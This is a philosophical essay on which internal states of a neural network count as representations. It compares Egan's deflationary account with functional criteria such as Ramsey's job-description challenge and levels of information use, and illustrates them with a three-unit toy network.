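# Which States Inside a Neural Network Are Representations? Deflationary and Functional Criteria Tested

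## Internal states, representations and the line between them

In philosophy of mind and cognitive science, a representation is a part of a system that stands for something else. On the usual account, a person can find the way home in the dark because some state of their brain stands for the layout of the streets. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain how people, animals and machines perform tasks. Researchers now commonly explain artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks produce their outputs, and describes the field's subject as networks' "internal representations and computations".

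A large network has many internal states, and it is not obvious that all of them represent anything. Some philosophical theories of representation require only that a state play a certain role in the system, or that it be useful to describe the state as being about something. These undemanding theories suit neural networks, which have no biology and no obvious inner life. But nearly every state may meet their criteria, in which case calling a state a representation conveys little. Whether these theories can distinguish the representational states of a trained network from the rest is partly a philosophical question. It is also partly an experimental one, because researchers with access to a network can read any number inside it, change that number and run the network again.

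### What a trained network contains

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, also called neurons. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that training gradually adjusts the weights. An algorithm measures the network's error on an example and changes the weights a little to reduce it, repeating this over millions or billions of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure, which then sets the weights, so they can build a network that works without knowing how it works.

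A language model's basic training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a good model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner use subject-verb agreement as a running example. It is convenient because everyone agrees on the right answer and on which property of the sentence makes it right.

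After training, a network's weights are fixed, but its *activations*, the numbers its units take on, vary with the input. The activations of one layer form a vector, which is the usual candidate for an internal state. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) divides the network in two at the layer of interest. The upstream system turns an input *s* into an activation *h(s)*, and the downstream system turns *h(s)* into the output. The downstream system receives information about the input only through *h(s)*.

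### Vehicle and content

The word "cat" on a page is a patch of ink with a shape and a position, and it is also about cats. Philosophers call the physical thing the *vehicle* and what it is about the *content*. The philosopher Frances Egan adds in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a representation can affect a process only through its vehicle. She also says that a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, so that there is a condition under which it is accurate.

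Usage varies on whether a state must carry content to be called a "vehicle". Martínez (2025) also applies the word to states that could carry content, in the encyclopedia article *Mental Representation*. This lets a theorist discuss a state before deciding whether it is about anything. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "internal state" for the same purpose in *Use and usability*, a joint review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists.

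If a unit in a network has the value 1 on some sentence, we can't tell what the 1 stands for without knowing the unit's values on other sentences. Harding therefore takes the vehicle to be the whole pattern of activations over a task *D*, rather than a single vector. This pattern is written *h(D)* = {*h(s)* | *s* ∈ *D*}, where *h(s)* is the activation on input *s*. The content would be some property *Z* of the inputs, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. A claim about representation then has the form "*h(D)* represents *Z*."

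Interpretability researchers often blur the distinction between a representation and what it represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that their common term "feature" sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This confusion matters in practice because which properties a model represents and which of its parts represent them are separate research questions. A researcher might have good evidence that a model tracks the language of a prompt without knowing which parts of the model do so.

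Martínez and Egan both distinguish two questions. The *status question* is what makes some states representational vehicles and others not. The *content question* is what a given representation is about. The line between representations and other internal states falls under the status question. Some theorists, including the philosopher Nicholas Shea, think nobody can settle either question without settling the other. They have a point, because it is hard to say that a state is wrong about the present case without saying what it is about.

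### Two uses of one word

Harding notes that in machine learning, "representation" is often just a synonym for "intermediate activation", so whatever a hidden layer computes counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues describe an only slightly stricter use, on which any non-constant function of the data is a representation of the data. This use requires only that the state carry information, meaning that it depends statistically on something.

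This permissive use lets computer scientists compare internal states mathematically, asking for example whether a network keeps separate factors in separate parts of its state, without first arguing about whether the states *really* represent. But Baker and colleagues observe that it also makes a heart rate a representation of excitement and green leaves a representation of past sunlight. Since statistical dependence runs both ways, causes also represent their effects.

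The permissive use also cannot account for mistakes. Baker and colleagues imagine a person wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. When the person reaches left for an object on the right, it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet the state of that system depends on the object's position exactly as tightly as it would without the glasses, so there is no error if representing only means carrying information.

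Philosophers of cognitive science generally want representations to help explain behaviour. Williams and colleagues define them as internal components whose function is to encode information about external things and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. On this view, a system succeeds at a task because it represents the relevant property, and would have failed otherwise. Misrepresentation can likewise explain failure. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT, a 2018 language model further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This may well be false, but it can be a candidate explanation only if BERT can represent a word as a verb, and can do so incorrectly. Saying that some layer was in some state would not explain the error, because every layer is in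 some state whatever the sentence.

Baker and colleagues treat the looser and stricter concepts as tools for different projects and decline to call any of them more correct. That seems right when the choice is only about vocabulary, as it is for an engineer who wants a shorter word for "hidden-layer activation". It does not help when a paper uses the loose sense to report that a property leaves a trace in the activations, then the strict sense to conclude that the model works by representing that property. Williams and colleagues suspect that the loose use is appealing because of the strict one, since people call activations representations on the assumption that they do a representational job.

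Even those who want an explanatory notion of representation disagree about whether the capacity for error should be a criterion. Millière and Buckner hold that this capacity distinguishes a genuine representation from a mere effect or a reflex. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation off its list of criteria, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

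### Three things called deflationary

The undemanding theories are often called "deflationary", which is confusing because at least three different positions go by that name or a similar one.

The deflationary idea comes from debates about truth. A deflationist about truth describes how people use the word "true" and doesn't look for a deeper nature behind that use. *Deflationary representation, inference, and practice* extends this to any concept: a substantive approach analyses the concept by some property or relation that explains its standard use, and a deflationary approach does not. Egan's theory of mental representation is deflationary in this sense. Egan (2026) writes in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that calling a state a representation "does not presuppose a special, substantive relation" between the state and what it is about. On her view, content is part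 of a useful description that theorists give of the state. She regards the states themselves, the vehicles, as being as real as anything else in a well-confirmed science.

Functional accounts define representation by role. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in 1978 that a vehicle's content must be "a function of its function in the system". On such an account, a state has to do the right job, but it needn't involve consciousness or resemble a sentence. The account may still be substantive in the sense just given, since it names the property that makes a state a representation, and the job may well include standing in some relation to the world. Many functional accounts are therefore not deflationary in Egan's sense, although they also set a low bar.

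The remaining position is about large language models and makes no claim about the concept of representation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) define a deflationist about these models as someone who denies that any attribution of mentality to them is accurate or appropriate. Millière and Buckner use "deflationary" in much the same way, for accounts that attribute the models' abilities to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

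Neither of these views requires the other. A person could accept Egan's theory and believe that chatbots have beliefs, or reject her theory and find the idea absurd. If anything, low requirements for having a mental state support the view that machines have some. Grzankowski and colleagues argue for some attributions of knowledge, belief and desire to language models, partly because these states can be understood in metaphysically undemanding terms. They advise more caution about consciousness, which cannot be understood that way. The clearest policy is to keep "deflationary account" for theories of Egan's kind and "functional account" for theories that define representation by role, and to use neither term for a denial of machine minds.

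### What would count as a good line

A criterion for representation has to exclude some states. Martínez reports broad agreement that river pebbles are not representations and that some activity in the brain's visual pathways probably is. Between these extremes is a large grey area that includes the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling of bacteria. Egan discusses the philosopher William Ramsey's conditions on a theory of representation, which rule out "pan-representationalism", the result that lots of plainly non-representational things qualify. A criterion for neural networks would fail in the same way if practically every activation satisfied it.

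A criterion can also be too strict, but it isn't necessarily so just because no state in a model passes it. Harding allows that talk of models representing linguistic properties might turn out to be entirely mistaken. If researchers applied a good criterion to a model and no state passed, they would have discovered something about the model, which they couldn't do with a criterion that no state could fail.

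Martínez asks for a *principled* way to tell representations from other internal states, and Egan says that positing representations should have real explanatory value. A rule that counted only states in even-numbered layers as representations would exclude many states, but it would be arbitrary. Intuitions about examples do not supply the principle either. Philosophers have argued for decades about the Watt governor, a device whose spinning arms rise as a steam engine speeds up, closing a valve that slows the engine down. Some say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed, while others see only a link in a causal chain. Egan concludes that intuitions about such devices settle very little, and the length of the dispute gives her some support.

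The line must also be testable. Harding requires that, given an account of representation, researchers could in principle test for a representation of a given property. They can already use *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations, and interventions, in which they alter a state and watch the output. The results still need interpretation. Barez and colleagues recount that work with probes between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks, and they urge care about which conclusions to draw from its presence.

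A criterion can meet some of these demands and fail others. The permissive use of "representation" is testable but excludes almost nothing. A rule that a state must mean something *to the system itself* might exclude a great deal, and for a serious reason, but it can't be tested until someone specifies what it requires.

### A network small enough to see through

Nobody can check a criterion by eye on a model with billions of weights. A network in which every fact is known in advance helps, because any remaining uncertainty is then about the criterion.

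Take a network that has one task, to say whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Two bits describe each sentence. The bit *a* is 1 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular. The bit *b* is 1 if the sentence is about food and 0 if it is not. Each bit is a fair coin toss, independent of the other, so the four combinations are equally common and the topic of a sentence gives no hint of its grammar. There are three hidden units:

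- *h*₁ = *a*
- *h*₂ = *b*
- *h*₃ = 1

The downstream system computes a score, 2·*h*₁ + 0·*h*₂ − *h*₃, and the network answers "plural" when the score is at least 0 and "singular" otherwise.

| Example | *a* | *b* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is lost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | singular |
| The soup is cold | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | singular |
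| The keys are lost | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | plural |
| The apples are ripe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | plural |

The network always gives the right answer. Substituting the values of the hidden units reduces the score to 2*a* − 1, which is 1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one, so the score does not depend on *b*. A designer chose the weights here, which matters to theories that tie representation to a history of learning. For those theories, one can suppose that training produced the same weights.

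In the loosest machine-learning sense, all three units are representations because they are intermediate activations. If constant functions do not count, only the first two qualify, and *h*₃ does not. The explanatory sense is harder to apply. The first unit looks like a standard example of a representation, but the network never errs, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the unit to be wrong. The second unit matches the topic of the sentence exactly as well as the first matches the number of the subject, but its weight in the score is zero. The third has the same value for every sentence, so it can hardly be *about* any of them, yet it is a term in the sum that decides the answer.

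## Egan's account: content as a useful description of a state

On Frances Egan's theory, a scientist studying the three-unit network would discover how its units affect the answer, and might then describe what the units are about because that description is useful. Egan set out the theory in a 2020 paper and developed it in *Deflating mental representation* (2025), the published version of her Jean Nicod lectures. The first of her three claims, the deflationary one, is that representing involves no special relation. In her summary of the book, she adds that content is not essential to a state, so the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. Her third claim is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. The book extends these claims from cognitive science to perception and to everyday talk of beliefs.

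### From physical states to a computed function

Egan's simplest example is a device that adds. Suppose it stores numbers as voltages. Voltages fluctuate, so an engineer treats everything close to 2 volts as one state, *s*₁, and everything close to 3 volts as another, *s*₂. Egan calls this grouping the *realization function*, and it picks out the vehicles. A further mapping, the *interpretation function* *f*, pairs each vehicle with a number: *s*₁ with 2 and *s*₂ with 3. When the device is in *s*₁ and *s*₂, its wiring causes it to enter a state *s*₃, which *f* pairs with 5. The device computes addition if the same holds for every pair of numbers it can handle:

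*f*(*s*₃) = *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂)

The numbers are the *mathematical contents* of the states. Facchin, in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, notes that mathematical contents can also be other things, such as vectors and labels in an image classifier. Whatever the contents are, the physical changes must correspond to the arguments and values of the function.

Egan does not think that this gives the device an interesting relation to the number 5. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, Orlandi's (2026) review of the book, explains Egan's comparison with measurement. When we say that an object has a mass of seven grams, we map a physical magnitude onto a scale of numbers. The mapping is informative about the object, but the object has no interesting relation to the number seven.

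### Edge detection and the gloss

Egan's main example from cognitive science is David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision. According to Marr, the visual system takes in the light intensity at each point of an image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and the Laplacian part responds to sharp changes in intensity.

A row of six points with intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50 shows the idea, if we leave out the blurring. For each of the four inner points, we add the two neighbouring values and subtract twice the point's own value, which gives 0, 40, −40 and 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, where the dark region meets the bright one.

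This arithmetic is defined without reference to edges, or even to light, so an auditory system could perform it on sounds. To explain why the arithmetic helps an animal see, the theorist has to add facts about the animal's surroundings. Sharp changes in light intensity usually occur at the boundaries of objects, so a system that detects the changes will usually find the boundaries. Egan calls such facts the *ecological component* of the theory. They concern causes and correlations, and a scientist can state them without words like "represents" or "means".

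Egan's "theory proper" consists of the function, the algorithm, the structures that carry it out and the ecological component. She argues that it fully explains why the animal succeeds at seeing and why it sometimes fails. If the theorist adds that a state of the visual system represents an edge, that is a *gloss*, an informal description that accompanies the theory.

Egan thinks glosses are very useful. Vision scientists set out to explain how people know where things are, and a gloss connects the mathematics to that question. It helps readers follow what a complicated system is doing, and it can stand in for a part of the theory that nobody has worked out yet. It also allows states to be right or wrong. Suppose a sharp shadow on a wall puts the visual system into the state that edges normally cause. In the theory proper, the shadow is just an unusual cause of that state, but under the gloss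 "edge of an object", the state is a mistake.

A theorist cannot choose just any gloss. Egan says a theorist could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing Dow Jones prices only if the states tracked the market, which would require a causal connection to it. The theorist must also be able to explain how the system uses the states to exercise the capacity in question.

This gives Egan a restricted answer to the status question. She says when an explanation of a cognitive capacity posits representations, but not what makes a state a representation in general. The explanation must identify states that play a causal role in the capacity and assign contents to them. A neural network model does this if it treats certain patterns of activation in the hidden units as causes of the capacity and glosses those patterns as being about something. A model that describes which conclusions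 a system should reach, but proposes no internal states that produce them, does not posit representations. Egan puts current Bayesian models of perception, which treat perception as inference from probabilities, in this group.

### What the frog's state is about

Egan thinks the facts about a state do not settle what the state represents, so she treats content as something theorists add. In her example, a state of a frog's visual system triggers the frog to shoot out its tongue when a fly passes. Philosophers have variously proposed that this state represents a fly, frog food or a small dark moving thing.

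Some theories base a state's content on what causes it, but all three descriptions fit the usual cause, and a fly-like pattern on the frog's retina also usually causes the state. Other theories base content on biological function, but a detector for any of the three would have fed the frog equally well, so it is hard to say which one the state's function is to detect. Still others appeal to structural similarity, such as that between a map and a city, but a set of states probably has the same structure as many different things.

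Scientists nevertheless attribute definite contents, and Egan thinks that content depends partly on what they want to explain. A biologist explaining the frog's role in its environment may say that the state represents a fly. Another, explaining how the state contributes to the frog's survival, may say that it represents food. "Small dark moving thing" is the better choice for explaining how the prey-catching mechanism works.

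Orlandi finds this argument unpersuasive and credits the philosopher William Ramsey with the same objection. Our inability to say exactly what the animal's state represents doesn't show that the state represents nothing, or that its content depends entirely on our interests. Some attributions are much worse than others because of facts about the mechanism, the animal and the environment. In *Defending Representation Realism*, Ramsey (2021) argues more broadly that deflationary theories either fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations.

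The objection is right about what the frog case shows. Suppose someone flicks a dark pellet past the frog and it snaps. Its state was mistaken if it represents a fly or food, but accurate if it represents a small dark moving thing. If the frog snaps when nothing is there, the state was mistaken on all three readings. A realist can therefore say that the state has a real but imprecise content, which makes it mistaken when nothing is there but doesn't determine whether it is mistaken about the pellet. Egan can reply that scientists who call the pellet a mistake are using a more precise content than the facts determine. So the case supports her claim that our interests partly determine which content we assign, but it does not show that the state would have no content without a gloss.

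Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had another content. Even if hearing and vision compute the same function, their states may be of different kinds because they represent different things. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures and where. *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) similarly objects that Egan leaves it unclear whether a state's internal make-up or its environment determines what kind of state it is.

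### Whether mathematical content is any better off

Egan keeps content about the world out of the theory proper, so she can let our interests help fix it. But mathematical content is part of the theory proper, and Facchin argues that it is just as indeterminate. For example, we can pair the states of an adder that handles the numbers from 1 to 9 with US presidents in order of office, instead of with numbers. When the device takes 7 and 9 to 16, it also takes Jackson and Harrison to Lincoln. Its physical changes match the function on presidents as well as they match addition.

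In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir reports Egan's response in the book that such deviant mappings explain nothing. According to Egan, mathematical content is meant to describe the causal organisation behind a capacity, and talk of presidents does not help with that. Shagrir thinks this response does not work against a less contrived example. An electronic gate gives a high voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high. The gate computes OR if high stands for true, but it computes AND if high stands for false, because its output is then false when at least one input is false.

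Shagrir then connects the gate to an arm with two touch sensors. In one arrangement, a touch produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if something touches either sensor. In the other, a touch produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if something touches both. OR explains the arm's movements in the first arrangement, and AND explains them in the second, although the gate is the same. Shagrir infers that what the voltages represent can determine which function the gate computes. If so, and if content is a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too, which conflicts with Egan's view that computation is real.

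In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the relevant facts are causal facts about which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them. She says these facts fully determine the computation, without any appeal to content.

Egan seems to be right about the arm. An engineer can work out from the wiring when it will move, without deciding what any voltage means. The choice between "AND" and "OR" then looks like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But the less this choice matters, the less mathematical content resembles content. Orlandi wonders whether it should be called content at all, since it amounts to a mapping between a mathematical description and the states of a system. Egan comes close to agreeing when she writes that there is "little point" in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors.

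Facchin's other objection comes from artificial networks. An *adversarial example* is an input altered so slightly that people notice no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it with high confidence. Engineers know which function a classifier computes, yet these errors surprised them. Other classifiers are also likely to mislabel the same altered image in the same way, even though their weights, and so their mathematical contents, are different.

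Facchin argues that the proposed explanations rely on content about the world. He cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who distinguish image features that still guide classification correctly after the alteration from those that do not. They attribute the errors to classifiers' reliance on the fragile features. Facchin takes "features" here to mean representations of properties of things in the world.

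The example shows that someone can know every weight in a network and still be unable to explain what it does, but it is less clear that content is what they are missing. A fragile feature is a pattern that correlates with the correct label in ordinary images but not in altered ones, and Egan's ecological component consists of such correlations. Facchin objects that altered images also fool classifiers trained on different data, but separate collections of photographs may well contain the same fragile patterns.

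### Real vehicles and pragmatic contents

Egan is a realist about vehicles but not about their contents. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call this combination unstable because scientists rely on content to find the vehicles. Neuroscientists choose a variable, such as the onset of a cue, and look for neural signals that correlate with it. They provisionally take those signals to represent the variable. As results come in, they revise the content and the vehicle together, and may decide, for instance, that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan will have to become either a pragmatist about vehicles too or a realist about content.

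In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan responds that the cue is one of the objective facts that help determine content, not the content itself. The cue's causal relation to the signal belongs to the theory proper. Provisionally attributing content may lead scientists to a vehicle even though that content is not one of the vehicle's essential properties. She adds that scientists want theories that hold even in settings where a particular gloss would not apply.

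Egan had already made a similar reply to the philosopher William Bechtel about place cells, cells in the rat's hippocampus that respond to particular regions of its surroundings. Bechtel holds that researchers aim to find out what such cells represent. Egan thinks researchers have done the main work once they know what makes a cell fire and how the firing helps control behaviour.

The same problem arises in artificial networks, although researchers can read every number in them. They have to decide whether the vehicle is a single unit, a direction in activation space or a whole layer, and they often decide by looking for a property that the activations track. Egan's reply works here if they can check this choice without settling what the states are about. One way is to intervene on the proposed vehicle and see whether the output changes as their account of the causal organisation predicts.

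### What is left for representation to explain

The philosophers Hutto and Myin hold that some forms of cognition involve no content. In 2013 they argued that correlations and biological functions are not enough for content, so a naturalist cannot explain where content comes from. They called this the "hard problem of content". In their view, theorists could abandon content, hope to find some other natural basis for it, or accept it as a basic feature of the world. Egan proposes to keep content, accept that it is partly pragmatic, and confine it to the gloss.

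In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin argue that deflationary theories undercut the reason for positing representations. If talk of content may be only convenient labelling, the arguments for deflationism are also reasons to think that some cognition has no content.

Egan accepts much of this. In a passage from her book, quoted in Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, she says that eliminativists are right in a sense. If science succeeds in explaining our cognitive capacities, the notions of representation and content will eventually drop out of the explanation. Her 2020 paper compares this to the way biochemistry explains life without a special vital force. A successful reduction often seems to lose the thing it was supposed to explain, so she thinks a gloss is needed to show how the two are connected.

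Chirimuuta objects that a science that allows only causal relations cannot *discover* that relations of meaning are less real. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that her account does not require anyone to choose between the scientific picture and the everyday one. She rejects the assumption that a theory of a cognitive capacity must describe it in representational terms.

Egan's disagreement with Hutto and Myin about how science explains cognition is therefore fairly small. Both sides can explain cognition by citing causal facts. Egan keeps the vocabulary of representation because it is useful and because she thinks the vehicles are real.

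### The theory applied to the three-unit network

The following application of Egan's account to the three-unit network is not her own. In this network, *h*₁ matches the number of the subject, *h*₂ matches the topic, and *h*₃ is always 1. The score is 2·*h*₁ + 0·*h*₂ − *h*₃.

Suppose a theorist takes the computed function to map the hidden units' values to the score. This function has three arguments, one for each unit, so all three units have mathematical content. This includes the constant unit and the second unit, even though the network multiplies the second unit's value by zero.

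Alternatively, the theorist could take the function to run from the sentence to the answer, which does not depend on the topic. Explaining how the network computes this function requires *h*₁ and also *h*₃, because without *h*₃ a singular subject would give a score of 0 and the network would answer "plural" every time. But the explanation can leave out *h*₂. Egan has a reason to prefer this description, since it isolates what lets the network tell singular from plural. Still, *h*₂ loses its mathematical content because of the theorist's choice of function, without any change in the unit itself.

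Content about the world depends on the theorist's purpose even for *h*₁. A linguist would say that it represents a grammatically plural subject. Someone who wants to know whether a text mentions several objects might say that it represents more than one thing. These glosses usually match, but they differ for "The scissors are lost" when there is only one pair. The subject is plural, so *h*₁ is 1, which is accurate on the linguist's gloss but mistaken on the other.

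A theorist explaining how the network judges number has no reason to gloss *h*₂, because the network doesn't use it. If an engineer added an output that reported the topic, "food" would become a reasonable gloss, although *h*₂ itself would not have changed. Because the constant unit never varies, no correlation could support a gloss for it.

### A line relative to an explanation

On Egan's theory, within an explanation of how the network judges number, *h*₁ is a representation with content about the world, *h*₂ is not a representation, and *h*₃ is a working part with at most mathematical content. These distinctions depend on the causal role and the gloss, because mathematical content alone would exclude very little. Facchin points out that a theorist can map any physical system onto a machine with a single state that never changes. Egan also says, in *How to think about mental content*, that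 we want more than a definition on which a state carries information whenever a mapping assigns it a content.

Egan's theory does not settle once and for all which states of a network are representations, and she would not regard this as a defect. She doubts that there is an interesting general account of what a representation is, because the concept may work differently in different contexts. Attempts to find a natural relation that fixes content have not produced determinate contents. If one succeeded, she expects its conditions would be too complicated to tell us much about meaning. Mindless systems such as plants, whose internal clocks arguably represent the time of day, might also satisfy those conditions.

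Egan also suspects that theorists who claim to do without human interests rely on them anyway. Nicholas Shea, in his replies to reviewers of *Representation in Cognitive Science*, reports that she makes this complaint about his realist theory. She thinks that causes and correlations already explain what a system does, so a distinction between representations and other states that didn't depend on human interests would add nothing to the explanation.

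Egan's position is consistent, but it means that "Is this state a representation?" has no answer until someone says what they are trying to explain. Two research teams studying different abilities of the same network could classify the same state differently, and both could be right.

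## Accounts that define a representation by what it does

On Egan's theory, what a theorist wants to explain helps decide which states are representations. On functional accounts, a state is a representation because of the job it does in the system. That job is hard to describe. If it is only to respond to one thing and affect another, then practically every working part of a machine is a representation.

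### The job description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, asked what a physical state must do to function as a representation inside a system. He called this the "job-description challenge" and distinguished it from the question of what the state is about. The challenge is a version of the status question.

Ramsey was a graduate student in San Diego in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models, the small precursors of today's neural networks. He kept asking how the units in these models functioned as representations, and often got a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?"

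He answered that they could be acting as relays. He illustrates the difference with imaginary driverless cars that have to get round an S-shaped track. One car has rods on its sides, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns the other way. Another car contains a groove in the shape of the track. A rudder slides along the groove, and the front wheels point wherever the rudder points. This car stays on course because the bends in the groove match the bends in the track, and it is hard to explain its success without mentioning the match. The rods respond reliably to the walls, but once we know that a push on one side turns the wheel towards the other, saying that a pushed rod *represents* a wall adds nothing to the explanation.

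Ramsey accepts that states like the groove are representations, usually called *structural representations*. He calls states like the rods *receptors* and denies that they represent anything. Connectionists said that a hidden unit in the networks of his day represented some feature of the input because it responded to that feature, which is what a receptor does. Ramsey concluded that such units were relays, and that researchers could stop talking about their content "without any real explanatory loss". He also denied that a network's weights collectively represent its know-how. The weights dispose the network to behave in certain ways, but he saw no reason to call a disposition a representation.

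He thought that whether brains use representations is an empirical question, and that connectionist theories might still turn out to be good theories that their supporters had misdescribed. If so, they would resemble Clark Hull's behaviourism, which also posited internal states between stimulus and response, more than they would resemble theories that explain thinking by the manipulation of symbols.

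His best argument is in the book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, where he asks the reader to imagine a non-representational explanation of some mental ability. It would presumably describe internal states that respond to particular inputs, and an architecture that produces the right performance. But under the prevailing use of "representation", those states represent the inputs and that architecture represents the system's know-how. Every mechanism would then count as representational, so the claim that minds use representations could never turn out to be false.

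This is a good reason to reject the prevailing usage, but it doesn't show that receptors never represent. Ramsey's own standard is so severe that even the most promising unit in the three-unit network, *h*₁, would seem to fail it. *h*₁ is 1 when the subject is plural, and it raises the score when it is 1. There is little else to say about it, so it looks like a relay.

Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, deny that there is a real difference between receptors and structural representations. They use a definition from the psychologist Randy Gallistel, on which one structure represents another if it meets three conditions:

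- The two structures are homomorphic, meaning that relations within one mirror relations within the other.
- A flow of information between them sustains the match.
- The system uses its internal structure to deal successfully with the external one.

Any state that carries information about something meets the homomorphism condition, if only in a simple way. A car's oil light has two states, which match two conditions of the oil. The light is in effect a very small map, and so is *h*₁, whose two values match singular and plural subjects.

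The argument rescues *h*₁, but it also lets very simple states count as maps. If a warning light qualifies, then states must be excluded mainly by the requirement that the system *use* them. Morgan and Piccinini also reply more directly that neuroscientists do posit elaborate structural representations. In one model of eye control, a brainstem network has a line of stable states, one for each position the eye can take, and it holds the gaze steady by staying in the right one. In a well-known model of place cells, the cells jointly form a map of the animal's surroundings, and the modellers say that calling a single cell a representation is misleading. Hidden units might likewise be receptors individually and a map together. Ramsey's verdict on individual units would then be correct but would leave open whether a network represents.

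### Carrying information, being usable and being used

The three levels in Baker and colleagues' review put the common functional criteria in order. At Level 1 a representation carries information, at Level 2 the system could use that information, and at Level 3 the system does use it.

Level 1 is the permissive use of "representation" common in machine learning. It excludes little besides states that never vary and states whose correlation with a property is spurious. It also allows one state to represent several things at once. For example, some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. At Level 1, such a cell represents an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture.

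A state meets Level 2 if the information it carries is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format the system could feasibly use, or both. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, since the rest of the visual system has no other input. That information is too tangled for a simple decoder, such as a weighted sum of the signals, to extract at the retina, but a simple decoder can extract it further along the visual pathway. Under Level 1 the intervening stages look pointless, because processing a signal can never add information about its source, but under Level 2 they clearly serve to put the information into a usable form.

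Level 2 therefore excludes a good deal, but what it excludes depends on the researcher's assumptions. If we describe a rat's task as finding its way through a maze, the texture of the walls is irrelevant. If we describe the task as finding food, the texture may matter, because the rat may use it to judge which walls it can climb. Assumptions about the decoder also matter, since an encrypted file is usable only to someone who has the key. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 does not settle disagreements over such assumptions.

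At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system actually uses the information it carries, rather than merely being able to use it. In one standard experiment, a subject watches a field of moving dots and judges which way the whole field is drifting. Many states of the subject's nervous system carry potentially useful information about the motion of single dots or clusters, but at Level 3 only the states that contribute to the judgement represent the direction of motion. Neuroscientists hold that the brain area MT represents this direction partly because intervening on it changes monkeys' decisions in similar tasks.

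The three-unit network shows why use alone can't replace information. The unit *h*₂ carries perfect information about the sentence's topic, which any decoder could read, but its weight in the score is zero, so Level 3 excludes it. The constant unit *h*₃ does affect the answer. If influence on the output were enough, *h*₃ would be a representation, though there is nothing it could represent. Ramsey, quoted in *Representation in large language models*, later complained that the representational theory of mind was turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". To avoid that result, a Level 3 account must require that a state carry information and that the system use the state *because of* that information.

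Requiring actual use may also be too strict for some purposes. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. The stored phrase doesn't help them understand or answer anyone yet, but it will once they learn the language. A researcher who studies learning has good reason to count it as a representation already.

Even Level 3 is a modest standard. It seems to require a *user*, but Baker and colleagues use that word in a deflationary sense, for whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task. The user need not be a small person inside who reads the representations, and in the three-unit network it is one line of arithmetic.

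When these reviewers presented their work at a neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some visitors said they thought at a higher level than they published at, and none said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers think of representations as information that is actually used, even when their evidence shows only that the information is present.

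### Effects that fit the content

The philosopher Rosa Cao, one of the review's co-authors, defends a pragmatic view that makes Level 3 more exact. On her view, a state is a representation if researchers can reliably pick it out with some probe, and if intervening on it has the effects that its supposed role predicts, not just any effect. If we set *h*₁ to 0 while the network processes "The keys are lost", the network answers "singular", as it would for a singular subject. Setting *h*₃ to 0 also changes some answers, but *h*₃ never varied with any property of the sentences, so we can't describe the change as swapping one content for another.

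This requirement excludes inert states, and also combinations of activations that a theorist has cobbled together because they happen to correlate with something. It remains minimal, since it makes no demands on the system's history or biology. It is also relative to a purpose. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, separates at least four notions that go by the same name:

- a person's own thoughts and experiences
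- patterns of activity that vary with something of interest
- whatever plays the role of standing in for something
- a scheme that maps a class of contents onto a class of physical configurations

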